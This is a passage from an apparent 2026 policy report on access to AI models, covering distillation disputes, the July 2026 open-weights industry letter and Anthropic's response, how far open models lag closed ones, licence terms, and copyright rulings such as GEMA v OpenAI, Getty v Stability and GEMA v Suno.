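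The sceptics also point to what Chinese developers have built themselves. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cited K3's technical innovations and objected that the White House had shown no evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offers another reason for doubt. Anthropic warned in September that the model's hacking ability rivalled that of Claude Mythos, but only selected organisations could use Mythos, so Z.ai would have had great difficulty distilling that ability from it. Z.ai's own security training is a simpler explanation, although the company could still have distilled general coding skills from other American models.

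Kratsios, of the White House, wrote in April that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, though their developers can sell them more cheaply (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). On the public evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers considerable time and money on particular skills, such as coding and using software tools, but it probably does not explain most of their progress. A firmer estimate would require training the same model with and without answers from American models and comparing the results, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

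## The July 2026 industry letter on open weights

If distillation explains only part of how Chinese developers keep up, ending it will not stop them from publishing strong models that anyone can download. In July 2026, some US officials wanted to restrict the models themselves. On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter asking policymakers not to restrict them. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including every leading American AI developer except Anthropic.

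### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot admitted that K3 did not match the best closed models overall, but demand still exceeded the company's computing power, and within three days Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions (Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

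On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights as a 1.56-terabyte download. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. Other companies could now serve the customers Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to serve.

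K3 also revived old plans in Washington. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access to their models without a licence. The department had also drafted rules against Chinese open-source models under its powers to protect supply chains. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these efforts, but some of those officials had since left. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

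Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI did not ask for a ban. Its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

### What the signers wanted

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The signers argue that downloadable models let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They also expect more competition and want customers to be able to keep their data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier. Such dependence was an obvious concern because the export order had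 taken Fable 5 offline six weeks earlier.

They ask policymakers to:

- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models"
- deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures, without broad limits on distillation

The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They mainly respond that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face's experience after its break-in supports this, though a closed developer could also have helped by verifying who was asking.

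The letter's weakest part is the word "premature". The signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but do not explain how much evidence would justify a restriction. A government cannot recall an open model after the first serious incident, which is why Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

### From 25 signatures to more than 270

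The first version of the letter had 25 signers, including Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The number of signers had passed 50 by 25 July (Nichols 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

Arkolith's *Open-Weight AI Letter Turns Policy Into a Cost Fight* describes a list of 35 names, dated that Saturday, that already included OpenAI. Google had joined by the end of the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies on 2 August. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports Microsoft's figure of more than 270 for the following day.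 Microsoft has since closed the list.

### What the signers had to gain

Axios pointed out that how a company makes money is a good guide to its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, and each additional model people run adds to demand for them, whoever trained it. Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models. Three days after the letter, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models as tools for defence.

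Cloud companies rent out the computers that run these models. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock has offered models from Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team alongside American ones (eWeek's *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models*). Amazon is also Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), so it stood to earn money from both sides of the argument.

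Many other signers are customers who want lower bills. Two weeks before the letter, Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that companies were moving some work to cheaper open models. Uber, which later signed, had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Developers such as Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere compete with larger rivals partly through open release. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst also gave a political reason, arguing that the people who use AI should control it.

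OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain, because cheap open models compete with the closed ones they sell. But both companies also publish some open models, so signing was not entirely against their interests. The letter does not commit signatories to publish a frontier model or oppose safety tests, and OpenAI could sign it while still asking for a national framework. Staying off the list was also becoming embarrassing. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, writes that the absence of the three leading closed developers quickly became the main story, which led two of them to reconsider. OpenAI signed even though its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape".

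Some companies supported the letter while also accepting restricted access. Eight of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners signed it, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They wanted open models to remain legal while they used a closed one that most of their competitors could not get.

### Why Anthropic did not sign

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

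Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military dominance or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and security services.

He is also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Here he thinks open models may well be riskier, since nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because the people planning such attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes other measures:

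- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and should act against smuggling and other ways around the controls.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

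Amodei disputes the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His best example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. A software company can send out a patch overnight, so experience with open-source software is a poor guide to biology. The signers offer no separate argument about biology.

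Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, was unconvinced. In his headline, he accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He thinks distillation is a way of learning from other people's work, much like the training of every frontier model, and calls the accusation of theft "nonsense". He says Anthropic is badly placed to complain because it paid authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. He also thinks restrictions would backfire, because the next generation of software will be built on whichever open models are good and available, and American limits would ensure that those are foreign.

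The headline is exaggerated, since Amodei's rules would not affect most open models, but Masnick is right that they would affect the strongest ones. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers who make most of the strongest open models. Mandatory tests could also be much harder for an open model to pass. If testers remove the safeguards first, as an attacker could, an open model may fail at a level of capability where a closed model with good filters would pass. That difference may be justified, but it would effectively ban publishing some models, and Amodei does not say where the threshold should be.

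Enforcement is even harder. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global and would need China's cooperation, which he thinks is possible for biological weapons. Without that cooperation, the United States could not make Moonshot submit a model for testing before publishing it. It could bar the model from the American market, as Just Security suggests, but Amodei himself argues that keeping American businesses from using a model does little to stop attackers.

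Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells only closed models. The Next Web noted that it was the one company in the argument with "a direct commercial injury to point at", because the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Yet some employees of companies that signed the letter shared Anthropic's concerns. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that on 28 July Anthropic joined more than 1,100 AI employees, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development.

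### What the government decided

On 4 August, 11 days after the letter, White House officials told AI companies that the new review framework would not cover open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Officials said at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models later (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that a jump in capability could bring an open model under review.

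The government did not ban Chinese open models either. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou sees a narrower response that includes procurement bans and support for American open models.

These decisions gave the signers what they most wanted, but there is little proof that the letter caused them. Huang met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the August meeting, so Nvidia had a chance to make its case. However, Axios reported on the day of the letter that the administration was already defending open models. British and American government testers had also just found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than other frontier models, which made a ban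 seem less urgent.

Diplomacy is another possible explanation. In June, before K3 was public, the administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). An interagency panel had already approved the listings.

The letter's most plausible effect was on the companies. By 27 July, OpenAI and Google had signed it and Anthropic had rejected a ban in writing, so officials who wanted a ban could no longer cite a leading American developer that openly supported them. This probably helped people in the administration who already opposed a ban.

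The signers' other requests were less successful. An exemption from review does not provide computing power or shared datasets. The White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI (Stan 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, for example by renting them from a data centre abroad. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule is much closer to Amodei's first proposal than to anything in the letter. Americans can still download Chinese models, but if the rule works, future ones will be weaker than they would otherwise have been.

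### How far open models are behind

The case for restricting a closed model depends partly on how soon people can download a similar model. Researchers usually express this lag in months. They take a new open model's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. Comparing any single pair of models is rough, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for these two mostly overlap (148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro). An average is more reliable, and in May Epoch found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January.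 That lag was equal to eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure with other data. It signed the letter and favours open AI, so the agreement with Epoch, which did not sign, is reassuring. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can handle. METR gives a model tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these lengths for open and closed models and found a lag of 4.4 months. In its data, the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

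2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

If a closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly does, the best open model of the same date would do the same for tasks of about seven hours.

Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in a little under a year. This forecast is uncertain, because Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified and Epoch found that the gap had widened slightly by May, from about three months in October 2025.

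The gap is also larger for some abilities than for others.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
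| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

The British estimate comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's later estimates come from its *Open-weight models*. A six- or seven-month lag in cyber capabilities gives defenders somewhat more time than the general figure suggests, but still a short time compared with what many open-source projects need to fix their flaws.

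### What the gap leaves out

Measuring the lag in months can understate how far open models trail closed ones in ability. In June, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Fable 5, scored 60 (yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*). When closed models suddenly improve, the gap in ability widens immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

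Lambert (2026) objects in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number also obscures which abilities the models have. K3's abilities, for example, are uneven. In results Mozilla collected, most of them reported by the developers themselves, K3 ranked first at building websites and nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at working in a computer's command line (88.3 against 88.8). But Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which under the usual Elo formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. A law firm and a web designer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether an open model is good enough.

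Models that score well can still be hard to use. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaints were the cost of computing (27%) and worries about security, privacy or compliance (26%). The best model that can run on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. With a full server, the difference falls to ten points.

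For safety, the gap between open and closed models can matter less than whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. On 29 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that model endangers users who have not yet received a fix, even if a closed model is half a year ahead.

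Many customers already find open models good enough. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. The figures exclude requests made outside OpenRouter, such as those from customers who buy directly from a closed developer. Newer open models also come from outside China. Nichols reports that Cohere, for example, released Command A+, its most powerful model so far, as open source in 2026.

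### Licences with limits

A developer can publish the weights and still restrict their use through a licence. Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models as a service also needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Alibaba, by contrast, released its much smaller Qwen3.8-27B in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

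These clauses of the K3 licence protect Moonshot's income and may bring in money from large hosts that would otherwise compete with it without paying, but they do nothing to stop criminals. A licence can also forbid harmful uses, as Meta's did with military ones. The alleged Chinese military use of Meta's models suggests that such a ban may achieve little against users beyond the reach of American courts.

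There is very little evidence on whether people obey these licences. One alleged breach does not show how common breaches are, and a developer may never learn who is running its model. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model (AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). This does not show whether Anysphere met the licence terms, but a company with customers and investors has reasons to be open about what it uses. Commercial conditions on large businesses are therefore probably easier to enforce than bans on misuse, which matter most when the user is hiding.

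### Gated downloads, researcher access and delay

*Beyond the Binary* proposes replacing the choice between open and closed with tiers, in which a developer opens a model only as far as evidence of its safety allows. Özcan and colleagues point out that a single rule for all open models makes little sense. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. A tiered rule could leave the small ones alone and reserve detailed tests for the few that might be dangerous. Both the signers, who fear broad restrictions, and Amodei, who wants to exempt less capable models, could accept that distinction.

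A gated download, like Google DeepMind's for AlphaFold 3, works best when the recipients are few and have something to lose, such as a university post or a research grant. For a popular general model with thousands of recipients, one leak would make the gate useless.

Verified access for researchers can avoid that risk if the weights stay on the developer's computers and approved scientists study them there. This would partly address the concern of Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, who told Axios that losing Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". But the developer could still refuse access to a critic or end a project, and the arrangement would not help a business that wants to run a cheap model on its own servers.

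Delayed release is the easiest of these options to combine with open weights. Moonshot waited 11 days between launching K3 as a service and publishing the weights. During that time, the British and American institutes tested K3's cyber capabilities, and they published their results four days before the weights became available. The delay gave outsiders a chance to find a serious problem while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. But no rule required Moonshot to wait for the results or act on them, and 11 days is too short for defenders to fix many of the vulnerabilities a dangerous model might find.

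The obstacle common to all these arrangements, according to Özcan and colleagues, is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer that delays its weights for six months gains little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, which is realistic because most estimates put open models only four to seven months behind.

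## Copyright holders' demands on models and their outputs

Most of the restrictions described so far respond to what a model can do, but copyright holders object to the material used to train it. A songwriter whose work a developer used without permission may want payment, deletion of the copied files or a ban on the model. Courts in Germany, Britain and the United States disagree about which of these the law allows. Record companies have used the dispute to set terms for what people may do with AI-generated music.

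Training can leave a model able to repeat parts of its training data, which researchers call memorisation. If an open-weight model has memorised a song, its weights may count as a copy of the song. Anyone who publishes the weights would then also be distributing the song, and anyone who stores them on a server would be copying it.

### GEMA v OpenAI: a model can contain a copy

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) accepted this argument on 11 November 2025. GEMA, a collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerns the lyrics of nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer".

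OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT questions like what the words of a song were or how its chorus went. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the answers had to come from the model. It reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four it mixed accurate lines with invented ones, but the court found the accurate passages original enough to be protected, including one of only 15 words from "Männer".

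OpenAI argued that users can steer a model into writing almost anything. To show this, it gave its model 13 riddles, such as six times six and another word for "without breath", whose combined answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court thought this example helped GEMA, whose lawyers had obtained lyrics without using riddles.

The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. A simple calculation shows why. The chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words. If a model gave each correct next word a probability of 0.1, the chance of producing the whole chorus would be 0.1<sup>25</sup>, which is practically zero. If it gave each one a probability of 0.95, the chance would be

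0.95<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.28

or better than one in four. A model is only that sure of every word if it has learned this particular sequence.

OpenAI's main defence was that nobody can point to the part of the model that holds a lyric. It said that the weights reflect patterns from the whole training set, and that the probability of a particular sequence of words emerges only when the model processes a prompt. The court considered this irrelevant. In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive directly or with technical help. An MP3 file is a copy even though it discards much of the original sound, and so is a JPEG file, even though some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. By the same reasoning, a model contains a lyric if its training enables it to generate the words recognisably.

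European copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training and covers the copies a developer makes while preparing training data. But it held that memorising a lyric goes beyond the exception, because the model has then absorbed the work itself as well as information about it. The court added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all.

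The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its models or answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose its revenue from the infringements and held it liable for damages. GEMA lost only its claims that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

OpenAI had asked for at least six months to adapt and warned that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany. The court refused the extra time because GEMA had sent a formal warning more than a year earlier and OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months. The court also pointed out that OpenAI could buy a licence and that customers could use other providers' models.

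The last point is optimistic. The court recorded that researchers have found no complete way to stop models from repeating training data, so competitors that trained on the same websites may have the same problem. A new model might also memorise the lyrics again unless OpenAI removed every copy from the training data. In practice, the ruling puts strong pressure on developers to buy a licence. The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

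### Getty v Stability AI: weights that store no copy

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court of Justice in London rejected a similar argument in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty, which licenses photographs, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Getty had dropped most of its original copyright case against Stability AI by the end of the trial. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because the claim lacked a link to the UK. It dropped its claim about the generator's pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. English courts have therefore still not decided whether training a model on protected works infringes copyright, as Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out.

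Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned importing the finished model into the UK and distributing it there. British law restricts trade in an "infringing copy", which can include something made abroad. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that importing the weights was unlawful because creating them would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026).

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, so a developer of open weights cannot escape the rule merely by offering a download instead of a disc. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's pictures. She accepted that exposure to the pictures had altered the weights during training, but described the finished weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" that they had learned (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). The copies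 Stability had made of the pictures while making the model were not enough to make the weights an infringing copy.

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### How far the two rulings conflict

The two courts worked with different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges long passages of its members' lyrics that ChatGPT had produced in answer to simple questions. In London, Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, and the judge found on the evidence that the model had never stored the pictures. Both courts could be right about memorisation, since they were considering different models and different works.

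The two courts still disagree on the law. Smith treated the fact that weights consist of learned patterns as a reason to conclude that they contain no copy. The Munich court thought a work could be fixed in mere probabilities if someone could extract it. Smith did not have to consider a model that outputs a whole song, and a British judge who did would have to decide whether learned patterns can ever store a work.

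Lawyers are also divided about the Munich approach. Förster (2026), a German law professor, notes that some legal scholars agree with the court that memorisation makes a copy in the model. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated incidental memorisation and the temporary copies made in training as infringements, which he says stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the purpose of the text-and-data-mining exception. He is wrong about the temporary copies, since the court expressly allowed those that developers need to prepare training data. His point about memorisation is stronger, because developers cannot easily tell in advance which of millions of texts a model will memorise, so they may not know whether the exception protects them until someone tests the finished model.

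### Consequences for open weights, APIs and hosts

The answer affects each form of access differently. The table extends the two courts' reasoning to cases that they did not all decide.

| | If the weights contain a copy | If the weights contain no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Publishing the weights may distribute the work, and each download makes another copy | Publishing them is lawful in this respect, though users may still generate infringing material |
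| Closed API | The developer may need a licence or a retrained model, even if filters block every infringing answer | Good filters may be enough |
| A company hosting another developer's model | Storing the weights may itself be unlawful copying | The risk comes mainly from the model's answers |

The Munich approach is riskiest for open-weight developers, because they cannot recall a model or make users keep its filters. If a court issued a similar ban against Moonshot over Kimi K3, the company could do little more than publish a corrected version. Under the London approach, Moonshot would not be distributing a song merely by publishing weights trained on it.

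With a closed model, the location of the servers also matters. OpenAI ran its models in several European countries, including Germany, so the Munich court had a copy in Germany to rule on. Moving the servers out of Germany might avoid that part of the claim, but OpenAI would still be liable for lyrics it showed to German users. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that Google, too, may be responsible when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, in the view of an adviser to the EU's top court. Providers therefore need good filters whatever the courts decide about weights.

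The position of hosts is the least certain. The Munich court contrasted OpenAI with hosting platforms and with suppliers of hardware or software, which merely help others to make works available. European courts hold such intermediaries liable only under further conditions, such as having played a central role and acted deliberately. But the court's comparison concerned the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, so it doesn't settle whether a cloud company makes an unlawful copy when it loads someone else's model onto a server in Germany. A company that chooses the model, stores the weights and sells access to them looks much less like a neutral intermediary than one that only rents out computers.

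### GEMA v Suno: a ban on offering the model

On 31 July 2026 the same court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). It ruled on six well-known pieces, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had copied recordings from YouTube by getting around a technical measure that hides the files' true addresses.

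GEMA's staff and lawyers typed the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", into Suno. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, so a matching tune was evidence that the model had memorised the music. They entered the same request 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings per request, so the "Atemlos" test should have produced 352. GEMA chose the clearest example for the court, but said its other attempts had also produced infringing songs.

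So many attempts make it hard to judge how often an ordinary user would get a recognisable tune. They are better evidence of what the model contains, since a model that had learned nothing specific about a song would probably not reproduce it even after hundreds of tries. The court found that the model had memorised the songs. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), published in the London journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, describes this as directly contradicting the Getty ruling.

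The court ordered Suno to stop four things:

- copying the songs in the United States to train a model
- storing them in a model in Germany
- offering such a model, or an application that uses it, in Germany
- reproducing altered versions of the songs and making them available to the public

The third ban uses copyright to control access directly. Suno's website runs in the United States, but an outside company keeps copies of the model on servers in Germany so that users there get their songs quickly. The order also forbids Suno to have others carry out the banned acts, so it cannot avoid the ban by leaving storage to a contractor. The ban names only six works and the models behind versions 3.5 and 4, but Suno cannot simply delete the six songs from a finished model as it would delete files.

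The court's ban on training done in the United States is more unusual. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the judgment the first in Europe to hold that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The Munich court accepted the case under a German law on collecting societies and applied United States copyright law to what happened there. A German court has no direct power over computers in the United States, but it can fine a company that wants to keep doing business in Germany.

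### Fair use and the Anthropic settlement

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it someone copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers argue that training is fair use because they copy works to learn general patterns and build something new, much as a writer learns from reading. Rights holders answer that developers copy entire works for profit, could pay for licences, and produce models that compete with the people whose work they copied.

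The Munich court ruled that fair use does not protect Suno's training of a music generator whose outputs reproduce the works it was trained on, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. The unlawful source of the recordings also counted against Suno. The German court's reading of US law does not bind American courts.

In June 2025, US district judge William Alsup took a much more favourable view of training in Bartz v Anthropic, in which three authors had sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. Alsup assumed, as they claimed, that the trained models retained compressed copies of the books, but still ruled that the training was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work. A court can therefore reach a different answer from those in Munich and London by accepting that weights contain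 copies but finding the copying lawful.

But Alsup held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library. In September 2025 the company agreed to settle the claims of a much larger group of authors and publishers for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books before legal fees. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require Anthropic to withdraw or retrain any model, and it left authors free to sue over infringing outputs.

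The authors received a large sum but gained no say over who could use the models or for what, so nothing changed for users of Claude. The remedy matched the wrong Alsup had found, which was how Anthropic acquired the books. It would not satisfy someone who, like GEMA, believes the finished model is itself an unlawful copy.

Other American judges may be less generous to developers. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided for Meta in a similar case, but mainly because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought developers would often lose if rights holders could show that large numbers of AI-generated works were damaging the market for the originals. Music companies are well placed to make that argument, because generated songs can compete directly with theirs for listeners.

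### Music licences as access terms

Universal Music and Warner Music, two of the largest record companies, settled lawsuits against AI music generators in late 2025, Universal with Udio in October and Warner with Suno in November. Both agreements included plans for new services in 2026 with models trained on licensed music. The agreements leave the services open to the public but restrict what users can download from them.

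Under Suno's earlier terms, which the Munich court recorded, free users could make ten songs a day for non-commercial use. Subscribers could make 500 songs for $10 a month or 2,000 for $30 a month, and could use them commercially. Users could download songs as audio or video files and publish them elsewhere.

| | Universal and Udio, as announced in October 2025 | Warner and Suno, as announced in November 2025 |
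|---|---|---|
| What users may make | New and customised music on a subscription service | Songs made with new, licensed models |
| What they may take away | Nothing: they stream and share songs within Udio | Free users: nothing, though they can play and share songs. Paying users: a limited number of downloads a month, with more for an extra fee |
| What happens to the old models | Udio keeps its existing service during the transition, with filtering and no downloads | Suno retires them when the licensed models launch |
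| Artists' consent | Artists choose whether to take part | Artists choose whether Suno may use their names, voices, likenesses and compositions in new songs |

Suno made an exception for Suno Studio, its more advanced editing tool, which was to keep unlimited downloads.

Udio disabled downloads when it announced its agreement with Universal, so paying customers could no longer save songs they had already made. After complaints, Udio allowed downloads again for 48 hours. Users of a closed service can thus lose features they paid for because of a contract between the provider and a copyright holder.

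The record companies have a clear reason to restrict downloads, since a song made on Udio can compete with Universal's artists on Spotify only if users can download it. Warner accepted more of this competition in return for limits and payment. Its agreement with Suno also went further than the Anthropic settlement in that Suno promised to retire its existing models.

A user who runs an open-weight music model at home can save every song it makes, and the developer cannot count these downloads or charge for them. If record companies insist on capping or charging for downloads, they will license their music mainly to closed services. Developers of open models would then have to rely on public-domain music, recordings whose owners accept free distribution, or a copyright exception.

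Artists' consent also depends on who negotiates. The record companies promised individual choice over voices and likenesses, which matters most to performers. GEMA asked songwriters and publishers to sign supplementary agreements that give it exclusive rights to license their works for AI training and outputs. One composer of "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" did not sign, but GEMA argued that the co-authors who had signed could enforce their rights without him. Collective licensing makes it much easier for a developer to buy rights to many songs at once, but gives each songwriter less control over which models use their songs.

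### Machine-readable licences

Unlike a record company dealing with a few music services, a small publisher cannot negotiate with every company whose software copies its website. The European text-and-data-mining exception lets rights holders reserve their rights in advance, but it is difficult to express the reservation in a form that web crawlers will recognise.

Whether a reservation was machine-readable was already in dispute in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA had put its reservation on its own website and required its licensees to declare one too. OpenAI replied that GEMA's notice was not machine-readable. It considered robots.txt, a small file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, the accepted market standard, and said it had respected such files when assembling its training data. GEMA disputed that OpenAI's crawlers had consistently done so. The court did not need to settle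 this argument, because it held that the exception does not cover memorised lyrics.

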